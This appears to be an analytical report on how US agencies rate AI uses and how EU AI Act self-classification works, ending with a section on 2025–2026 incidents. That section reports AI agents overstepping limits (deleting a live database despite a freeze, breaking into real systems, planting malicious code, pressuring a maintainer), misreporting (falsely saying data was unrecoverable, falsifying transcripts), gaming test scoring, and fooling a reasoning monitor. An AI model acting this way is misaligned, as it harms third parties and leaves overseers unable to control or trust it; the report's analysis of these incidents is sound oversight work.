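The definitions changed less than the procedure. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), AI was rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or "similarly significant" effect on a specific person or entity. The 2025 test is almost the same. The earlier safety definition was broader than the 2025 one. As quoted by Federal Budget IQ, it included AI that directly "produces an action", and the action or decision needed only the *potential* to affect safety significantly. The new wording could therefore give an agency a sound reason to drop a safety-impacting use in 2025, but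 little reason to drop a rights-impacting one.

Under M-25-21, agencies also no longer have to notify people of adverse decisions that involve AI or, where practicable, offer them a way to opt out, both of which M-24-10 required for rights-impacting uses.

### Following the same uses from 2024 to 2025

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matches entries that describe the same use to find out how ratings changed. The matching was difficult because the 2024 file had no identification numbers and agencies often renamed their uses.

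They first matched 1,162 pairs with identical or nearly identical titles. For the remaining entries, they compared every possible pair within an agency and calculated a similarity score:

score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

An algorithm then chose the best one-to-one pairing, and the first author checked the 186 most promising pairs by hand. He accepted 170, such as "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" paired with "Taxpayer 90", and rejected 16, such as "Climate Change Assessment Tool" paired with "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

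This gave 1,332 matches, of which 272 had been rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both in 2024.

| Rating in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact but judged not | Not high-impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 78 | 14 | 10 | 102 |
| Safety-impacting | 11 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Both | 139 | 0 | 14 | 153 |
| All | 228 | 16 | 28 | 272 |

Most ratings held: 84% of the 272 became high-impact. The other 44 no longer had to answer the questions about safeguards.

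Only one of the two lower ratings required an explanation. An agency had to explain in the inventory why it had judged a presumed high-impact use not to be high-impact, but it could leave the explanation blank if it simply chose "not high-impact". Agencies left it blank for 18 of the 28 uses they downgraded this way, including all those from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). They also chose simply "not high-impact" for all 14 downgraded uses that had been both rights- and safety-impacting.

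In 2024, for example, VA classified two ultrasound products, Vivid iq and Vivid E80/E90/E95, as rights- and safety-impacting. Their entries reported the same output in 2025, but VA kept only Vivid iq as high-impact and didn't explain the difference. OMB presumes that the medically relevant functions of medical devices are high-impact, so one would expect VA to have at least written a reason for not classifying Vivid E80/E90/E95 that way.

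VA might reply that the presumption never applied. OMB's list covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, so a use that fails this test arguably isn't on the list. If that reading is right, the presumption achieves very little, because an agency has to answer the main question, whether the AI serves as a principal basis, before the presumption applies.

About 800 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025. Some of these uses ended, but others may have changed too much for the researchers to recognise. If an agency renamed a use and lowered its rating at the same time, that use could easily have dropped out of the sample, so the true share of downgrades may be higher than one in six. Wrong matches could also have created false downgrades, but probably not many, since 87% of the matched pairs have nearly identical titles.

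### The reasons agencies wrote down

Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies judged 110 presumed high-impact uses not to be high-impact and wrote justifications for 109 of them. Das and colleagues found only 69 distinct texts among these justifications. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its justifications, which begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis" and then repeats OMB's definition.

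The 77 justifications other than those 32 contain at least 68 distinct texts, so word-for-word copying happened mainly at the Justice Department. Only 16 of the 110 uses are known to have had a higher rating in 2024, so the copied sentences are better evidence of how agencies overturn presumptions than of how they downgrade existing uses.

The shared sentence gives a conclusion without the facts behind it, so readers can't tell whether anyone examined the 32 systems. A lawyer could have examined each one carefully and reached the same conclusion. The department used the sentence for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search product whose outputs it described identically in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 the department classified Accurint as rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank, and in 2025 the question no longer applied.

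Some of the other justifications are original but don't address OMB's test, which is whether a decision is based on the output. Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), noted that its face matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers. In several entries, the Department of Energy stated that the system was still in development and that nobody had determined its impact, which is reasonable as long as somebody returns to the question before launch.

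DHS has often overturned the presumption. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed high-impact but judged not to be. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasoned that the tool only outputs standardised addresses, which aren't a principal basis for decisions about anyone. This explanation is better than the Justice Department's sentence because someone could check it by asking what officers do with the addresses. The reasoning looks weak if officers use them to decide whom to visit.

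### PATTERN, one tool with two ratings

PATTERN is a tool that scores how likely prisoners are to reoffend. It had two entries in the 2024 inventory, both classified as rights-impacting. In 2025 it again had two entries, from different Justice Department offices, and both listed a recidivism risk score as the output. The Office of Justice Programs rated it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

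Under OMB's rule, an agency first checks the presumed categories. These include risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and "determinations related to recidivism", so PATTERN seems to belong there. The agency then considers whether a decision could significantly affect someone's rights, which is easy to imagine for a prisoner. Finally, it has to determine whether staff use the score as a principal basis for such decisions.

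Two offices can honestly rate the same tool differently, because the rating depends on how the tool is used. But these ratings seem reversed. The Bureau of Prisons runs the federal prisons, while the Office of Justice Programs mainly funds research and local programmes, so the bureau is the more likely of the two to base decisions about prisoners on their scores.

The bureau may have a good answer, for example that its staff treat the score as one minor factor among many. If so, the bureau should publish it so that others can compare it with what happens to prisoners with high scores.

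### Ratings that changed around the deadline

Agencies changed more ratings around the April 2026 deadline. FedScoop reported that the Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. Both were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These could well be corrections, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. But the changes also meant that the agencies no longer had to apply the safeguards to these systems, just as the safeguards became due.

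The deadline also prompted VA to update its inventory. In the inventory file that Das and colleagues analysed, VA had left the question about potential impacts blank for 94 deployed high-impact uses. It later completed all nine answers for 90 deployed uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) missed the deadline and published its update in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its answers about safeguards. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operational since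 September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers, which had all read "in-progress". DHS moved one airport security tool up to high-impact.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that once DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". If an organisation deletes the old answers when it lowers a rating, it destroys the evidence a reviewer would need to check that decision later.

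Central guidance can also change which uses agencies rate as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants likely doesn't need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact, and ICE had given its own résumé-screening tool that rating before retiring it. Such guidance should make ratings more consistent, but if it is wrong, many agencies will make the same mistake.

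### Telling corrections from avoidance

The change of definition can explain only some of the 44 downgrades. Agencies downgraded six of the 17 uses they had classified as safety-impacting only, which fits the narrower wording on safety, though the numbers are small. But they also downgraded 24 of the 102 uses they had classified as rights-impacting only, and the definition hardly changed for those.

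The change in procedure is probably a better explanation. In 2024 an agency that thought a presumption was wrong needed a personal decision from its Chief AI Officer, so it may have accepted some high ratings to save trouble. Once the procedure became easier, the agency could correct those ratings. The easier procedure would also help an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why 44 uses moved down from the top categories while only 13 moved up from "neither" to high-impact. "Principal basis" is a hard category to apply, so officials will sometimes rate the same use differently from one year to the next, but that should move roughly as many uses up as down. However, agencies also acknowledged that another 44 uses rated "neither" in 2024 fell within a presumed category. This required them to write a justification, which an agency trying to avoid the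 requirements would be unlikely to volunteer to do.

The researchers studied only what agencies published, and an agency that left its public explanation blank may still have made a careful internal assessment. The internal file would be the most direct evidence. For any use in a category presumed to be high-impact, OMB can demand the written determination and could check whether its author described how staff use the output, and did so before the rating changed. Uses that went straight to "not high-impact" may have no such file.

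Independent reviewers could re-rate the 44 downgraded uses, mixed with 44 that stayed high-impact, without knowing which were which. They would need to see each system's inventory entry and how staff use the system. If they also rated the downgraded uses lower, most of the changes were probably correct. The test needs the uses that stayed high-impact for comparison because reviewers disagree even about easy cases, as the seven ethics boards did over the WISE Trial.

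Researchers could also check whether agencies tended to downgrade the uses that lacked safeguards. Suppose 80% of the uses that stayed high-impact had an impact assessment in 2024, but only 30% of the downgraded ones did. That would suggest agencies downgraded uses to avoid the required safeguards, although an agency might also have put off an assessment because it had always doubted the high-impact rating. Researchers should compare uses within each agency, because some agencies left the questions about safeguards blank for nearly all their uses.

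The best evidence of whether a scoring tool such as PATTERN is a principal basis for decisions is the decisions themselves. If a prison uses a cutoff, prisoners just above and just below it should be much alike in other respects, so if their treatment differs sharply, the score is a principal basis for the decision, whatever the agency wrote in the inventory.

Outside auditors have begun to look at the ratings. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, although the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact include applications for federal loans. In September 2026 its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). GAO has recommended that DHS verify the accuracy of its inventory submissions. An auditor who checks an inventory should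 include the uses that the agency rated "not high-impact" from the start, since nobody had to justify those ratings.

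## Self-classification under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells an AI system usually decides for itself whether the system is high-risk, much as US agencies rate their own AI uses. This decision is hard even for people who want to get it right. There are no good measurements of how often they misclassify systems, partly because experts are often unsure of the correct classification too.

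The Act classifies a system by the use its seller intends, but a user can give a general-purpose AI agent a high-risk task long after the seller has classified it.

### From intended purpose to risk category

The *provider* classifies the AI system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a *deployer*, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both. National authorities supervise the classifications, but a provider doesn't need their agreement before launching the system.

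To classify a system, the provider starts from its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Microsoft's test for sensitive uses is broader because it also covers misuse.

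The provider then compares the intended purpose with the Act's categories. The dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Category | What puts a system in it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A banned practice, such as social scoring | February 2025 (December 2026 for bans added this year) |
| High-risk: listed uses | A use listed in Annex III, unless an exemption applies | 2 December 2027 |
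| High-risk: products | A role in a product that needs an independent safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency duties only | Talking to people or generating content, for example | August 2026 (December 2026 for some existing systems) |
| Neither | Everything else | No specific duties |

The categories can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also meet the transparency duties.

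The product category covers AI that is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It applies only if product safety law requires a third party to assess the product. To find out whether it does, a provider may need to know the details of about 20 laws.

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Each area lists specific uses. Employment, for example, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose or area and so doesn't take it off the list. A recruiter who makes every final decision may still be using a high-risk system. The US "principal basis" test depends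 much more on the human's role.

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm and is intended only to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
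- prepare for an assessment covered by the list, for instance by indexing or translating files.

No exemption is available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. Ranking job applicants almost certainly counts as profiling. If it does, a provider can't claim the last exemption, broad as it looks, by arguing that the ranking merely prepares for the recruiter's decision.

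A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before launch, give the document to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. These duties don't cover a provider that decides its system was never intended for a listed use. There may be no official record of that decision, as with the US agencies' unexplained changes to "not high-impact".

### What the 2026 amendments changed

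*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Providers must still document their assessment and register exempt systems, but they have to enter less information when registering.

The amendments postponed the rules for listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for products from August 2027 to August 2028, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

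The delay also covers the classification rules, so authorities won't be able to examine a full set of documented exemptions for at least another year. A provider that lawfully launches a high-risk system before the cut-off date can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

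The EU also clarified the term "safety component". A component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI used solely for purposes such as comfort, convenience or better performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This should help the provider of a system that adjusts a building's heating for comfort, although someone still has to judge what would happen if the heating failed.

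The Commission's guidelines should eventually help too, since they include worked examples. They were due by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft in May and took comments until 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### How practitioners handled a guided questionnaire

The best evidence on how people cope with these questions comes from *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), by researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich. They turned the Act into an online questionnaire and tested it with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff, presumably Siemens. Two legal experts checked the questions. Users could open definitions, worked examples, links to the law and an expert's contact details.

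In the first round, 11 people each classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software to detect fights in live video from trains and a tool to estimate voltages in local electricity grids. Participants did better when they had a clear idea of what their system was for, and often struggled when it was unfinished or multipurpose. This suggests that screening an agent may be harder before it is built.

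Some mistakes came from the wording. When participants reached the prohibited practices, several thought about how someone could misuse their system rather than about its intended use, which often led them to the wrong category. Such mistakes probably put systems in too high a category, which would waste money but wouldn't let a risky system escape scrutiny. The term "safety component" is more worrying because EU machinery law defines it differently, so an engineer who knows that definition could confidently apply it here and get the wrong answer.

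Ten of the 11 participants answered a follow-up survey. Half of those who gave a rating agreed that they felt confident using the tool to classify a system by themselves. Only a quarter agreed that the wording had made questions difficult, but the researchers had sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

In the second round, 67 volunteers used the questionnaire unobserved.

| Among the 67 unobserved users | Number | Share |
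|---|---|---|
| Reported difficulty with particular questions | 21 | 31% |
| Named the product-law question when explaining their difficulty | 9 | 13% |
| Opened the expert contact | 6 | 9% |

At least 15 of the 21 people who reported difficulty therefore never opened the expert's details. Yet users rated having an expert available as the most helpful kind of support. Perhaps they liked knowing that help existed but didn't want to bother anyone, or found the definitions and examples to be enough. Either way, an organisation shouldn't rely on requesters to ask for help. Counting "Not sure" as a Yes, as the brokerage's form does, avoids this problem.

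The study measured difficulty and confidence, not accuracy. Schnitzer and colleagues saw several participants choose the wrong category, but they didn't score everyone's answers against a correct classification. The half who felt confident may have made as many mistakes as the rest. The 31% is not an error rate either, since someone can struggle with a question and answer it correctly, or misread it without noticing.

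### How often the answers are right

An earlier study by Hanif and colleagues did test accuracy, by giving people without legal training a decision tree based on the Act and checking whether they could classify AI systems correctly. Schnitzer and colleagues regard the results as early evidence that self-service classification is feasible. However, the test used a draft of the Act, and participants classified the researchers' examples, so they didn't have to work out what their own half-built system was for.

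Experts also find many systems hard to classify. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, reviewed 106 AI systems used in business. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk but couldn't classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. This review also relied on a draft of the Act, and the later exemptions and guidelines may have resolved some of the doubtful cases. Still, the result suggests that many misclassifications would come from the rules rather than from careless or dishonest providers.

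Language models could help with classification. In *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 invented uses of facial recognition and classified them under the Act, and compliance experts judged 94.5% of the classifications correct. GPT-4 had described each use in a fixed format that gave its domain, purpose, capability, user and the people affected, which made classification easier, since real requesters often leave some of this out. The experts also rated the model's answers instead of classifying each use themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree.

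In the same study, the model classified more than half of the uses as prohibited or high-risk, but the AI developers, who hadn't seen its classifications, considered most of them only slightly risky for society. Societal risk isn't the same as legal category, but if these developers had only had to state on a form whether a use was high-risk, they would probably have missed many of the uses that the law restricts.

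Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test in *TAI Scan Tool*, in which a model from the French company Mistral correctly classified all four scenarios it was given. With so few scenarios, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Two of the four also described the same system, one from the provider's side and one from the deployer's.

A user of the tool first ticks boxes about the system, and the model assesses the system only if the answers indicate that it is neither prohibited nor high-risk. This is a good use of the model because it gives a second opinion on the systems where a miss is most likely. But three of the four test scenarios were prohibited or high-risk, so the test didn't show how well the model would find the rare high-risk system among those their owners had cleared.

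Both models are now old, and current models would probably classify a clear description more accurately, but they would still get the wrong answer if the description left out the high-risk use.

A better test would have 100 real systems classified by their developers, a current model and several lawyers working independently. Researchers could then count how often the developers and the model chose a lower risk category than the lawyers did. They would exclude the systems on which the lawyers disagreed and report how many there were. The test should include the developers' original descriptions, because summaries written by researchers would hide what the developers left out.

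### When the user supplies the high-risk task

Suppose a software company sells an office agent that can read email, open attachments and use websites. An employer buys it, and staff use it to sort their inboxes and book travel. Neither task is listed in Annex III. Then a recruiter asks the agent to read 200 applications in her inbox and rank the best ten.

Ranking applicants is a listed use, and no exemption is available because it involves profiling. But the recruiter created this use with one sentence, and the agent's software, tools and permissions are the same as they were that morning. An honest description of the agent, written before the employer bought it, might not have mentioned recruitment.

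On one reading, the software company is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements. The European Commission takes the view that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes them, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ranking job applicants is an obvious use of an office agent, so on this reading the agent would have been high-risk from the day it went on sale, even if every customer used it only to book flights.

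The law firm William Fry warns sellers of general-purpose systems and workplace copilots that prohibiting a use in their terms of service won't protect them unless the rest of their materials are consistent with the prohibition. For example, terms that forbid use in recruitment wouldn't be enough if the company's advertisements showed a recruiter using the system to sort CVs.

A good practical argument for this reading is that the software company can test the agent on job applications before selling it and add safeguards for all its customers at once. But it would have to meet the high-risk requirements for every listed use it hadn't excluded, from marking exams to assessing credit. Most providers would presumably exclude the whole list instead. The company could also argue that the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specified, and that it never specified recruitment. The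 Commission's draft treats a use as permitted unless the provider excludes it, but a court might not.

The other reading makes the employer responsible. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The article expressly covers general-purpose systems. If the software company had clearly and consistently ruled out recruitment, the employer would have introduced the high-risk purpose. The employer also knows the job, the applicants and how the recruiter will use the ranking.

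However, the employer may be unable to meet those obligations. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to examine recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the firm building such a system, which is responsible for compliance, may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. The employer with the office agent is in a weaker position, since it didn't build anything and may not know that it has become a provider.

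Article 25 requires the original provider to share documentation and technical access with the new provider, unless the original provider clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the employer responsible can therefore also leave it without the information it needs to comply. An employer in that position shouldn't use the agent to rank applicants.

It is also unclear whether a single request changes a system's intended purpose. A company that repackages an office agent as a recruitment product fits that description better than a recruiter who asks the agent to rank candidates. If the recruiter's request is only misuse, there may be no provider responsible for the ranking. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the question.

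Until then, providers and employers can reduce the problem without settling who is legally responsible. A provider that excludes recruitment can make the agent refuse to score or rank applicants, which is better evidence of its intentions than a sentence in the terms of service. The agent may miss some requests, such as a recruiter asking for "a summary of these people, most impressive first". An employer can search the agent's logs for words such as "applicant" and "CV" to see what staff are asking it to do.

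Dividing the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk category. One agent could put the applications into a common format, a second could score them, and a third could email the ten best to the recruiter. The first agent might be exempt by itself because its task is narrow and procedural. But under the draft guidelines, as quoted by the AI governance company Enzai, linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose count as a single system, and a part can lose its exemption if the combined system influences key aspects of the decision. The rule is sensible, but it works only if whoever classifies the agents knows they are connected. The supplier of the formatting agent may not know that the agent's output goes to another agent that scores people.

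## AI agents that caused harm within assigned tasks, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, several AI agents did damage, or tried to, while working on assigned tasks. One was building an app, and the others were taking cybersecurity tests. The danger came mostly from what the agents could access, and in at least two cases the people in charge were wrong about what that included.

The last column of this table estimates what a careful intake form could have caught if somebody had filled one in before the work began. These estimates are probably too generous, because it is easy to think of the right question after an incident.

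| Case | Assigned task | Setting and permissions as described | What happened | Could a form have caught it? (reconstruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Build a business app | User had ordered a freeze on changes | Agent deleted the live database | Yes, with a question about write access to live data |
| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July–September 2026 | Find hidden data at a made-up company | Simulation, no internet, no list of permitted targets | Agents broke into real systems | Partly: the missing list, but not the internet connection |
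| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July 2026 | A similar exercise | Internet on and safety filters off, both on purpose | Agent tried to plant malicious code in a real project | It would have flagged the test, but reviewers might have approved it |
| OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | Exploit software flaws in test targets | Each agent isolated from the others | About 700 agents joined an attack on another company | Probably not |

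### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the app's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It also incorrectly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

The purpose was about as ordinary as the brokerage analyst's status report. Only one of the six risk questions on the analyst's form, about acting without human review, would clearly be answered Yes here, and none covers deleting data. IMDA's list of risk factors would have worked better because it includes whether an agent can change things or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone.

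Even so, Lemkin might not have known the answers. Replit's product determined which database the agent could reach, and a customer who describes an app in plain English may never think about it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That separation protects users who would have filled in the form wrongly. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction not to make changes, and the agent still had the access to make them.

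### Tests with an internet connection nobody knew about

Anthropic tests its Claude models' hacking ability before releasing them. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic turns off its usual cybersecurity filters for these tests to measure the model's full ability.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In fact they were online, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and described all four in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. According to Anthropic, the outcomes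 were:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, in four separate runs, and reached a database of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security firm's credentials to enter its database.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside systems, and stopped when it realised they were real.
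- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

An intake form would have repeated the false statement about internet access, even if the people filling it in had promised to answer accurately, because they believed the statement was true. Someone could have found the error by trying to reach an outside website from the test machines. Anthropic lists a careful check of every internet connection among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

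Another gap was that none of the prompts said which systems the model was allowed to attack. A form with a field for permitted targets could have exposed this, because the field would have been blank. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

The incidents also went unnoticed for months. The earliest took place in January 2026, but Anthropic knew of none until July, when it began looking after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't detected anything. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs but missed the set that contained the January case, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

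### Would the truth have stopped them?

Anthropic at first leaned towards the view that the false description had caused the attacks, in which case a true one should have prevented them. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably reasonable grounds for thinking that everything around them was simulated.

By September, Anthropic had changed its view of the incident. It gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence separately, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise signs that the systems were real, but it explained them away or ignored them while trying to finish the task.

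The researchers also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding strong signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%.

An unambiguous notice worked better. When told in one line that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

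The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since run a harsher version of this experiment while investigating an incident of its own. In July 2026, it was testing models with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters off. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 10 of its 122 runs included actions outside the test's limits. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

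In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm.

For the replay, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, stopped the run just before the malicious submission and edited the summary that an agent keeps of its work during a long job. They made up to 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

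With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When a section telling it not to attack was then added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

Telling this model facts about its setting made no measurable difference to what it did, but a prohibition changed its behavior substantially. Intake forms mostly collect facts. A requester may correctly write that an agent will deal with real customers, but copying that sentence into the agent's prompt won't necessarily make it more careful. Reviewers have to turn the facts into limits. A limit that the model ignores in 12% of replays also needs an access control to enforce it.

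Timing may explain why Anthropic's single line stopped the original attack when AISI's 16 edits didn't. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model saw, whereas AISI put its statements in a summary of earlier work. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since. The original runs involved 10 to 34 hours of work, a long time for an instruction given at the start to stay effective.

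The general problem isn't confined to hacking, since Replit's agent ignored an explicit instruction on an ordinary job. But the exact rates from cybersecurity tests probably don't carry over to an office agent that writes status reports. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything and its usual safeguards are on. Järviniemi and colleagues say their results may not extend beyond cybersecurity tests.

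### An accurate form that might still have passed

In AISI's case, unlike in Anthropic's, the testers knew the real setting. A screening form they filled out honestly would have described a hacking agent with open internet access, no safety filters and nobody assigned to watch it live. Willison wrote that he found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters.

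But he wrote that afterwards. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, so its reviewers might well have approved the form. They misjudged how the models would behave. AISI hadn't told the models to avoid manipulating people, and Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that "such instructions were necessary when using models with alignment training". No answer on a form would have corrected that assumption, because the requesters and the reviewers shared it.

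### Hundreds of agents at once

OpenAI's incident is the hardest to catch with a screening form. The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

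About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

These numbers are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says the report discloses any redactions important to its conclusions.

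An intake form for this test would have described one agent, its task and its isolation, and that description would have been the same for every copy. The brokerage's form has no question about how many copies will run at once or what they will share. Such questions would have been worth asking, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, because OpenAI believed the isolation worked and would have said so.

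The incident also makes agents' own records look less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. A requester can similarly misdescribe an agent's setting to a reviewer.

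A reviewer who audits live agents should therefore have at least one record that the agents can't write to. In AISI's *Incident Report*, for example, the security team discovered the problem on 28 July through unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems.

### Tasks that nobody could finish

In the cybersecurity cases, agents were repeatedly given tasks that they could not complete, or had trouble completing, as intended. A screening form could have included a question about this. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks because the test's designers hadn't realised that some of the flaws couldn't be exploited. AISI had also mistakenly set some tasks with no apparent solution. Two of Anthropic's models turned to real systems when they had trouble reaching the fictional ones.

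The question would be what the agent should do if it can't complete the task. "Stop and tell the requester" is a good answer, and a reviewer can test it before launch by giving the agent an impossible task, such as asking a travel-booking agent for a hotel room in a town with no hotels. This question is also a reconstruction, and it wouldn't have prevented every case. Scientific American reports that in some of AISI's runs, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

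Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that people had wrongly lumped the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic had connected its tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents. He seems right about the tests, but monitoring alone probably wouldn't have prevented the loss of Lemkin's database.

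### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes different safeguards for each stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed environments and trains its most advanced ones without live internet access. During staff use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. After release, it adds protection against misuse by the public.

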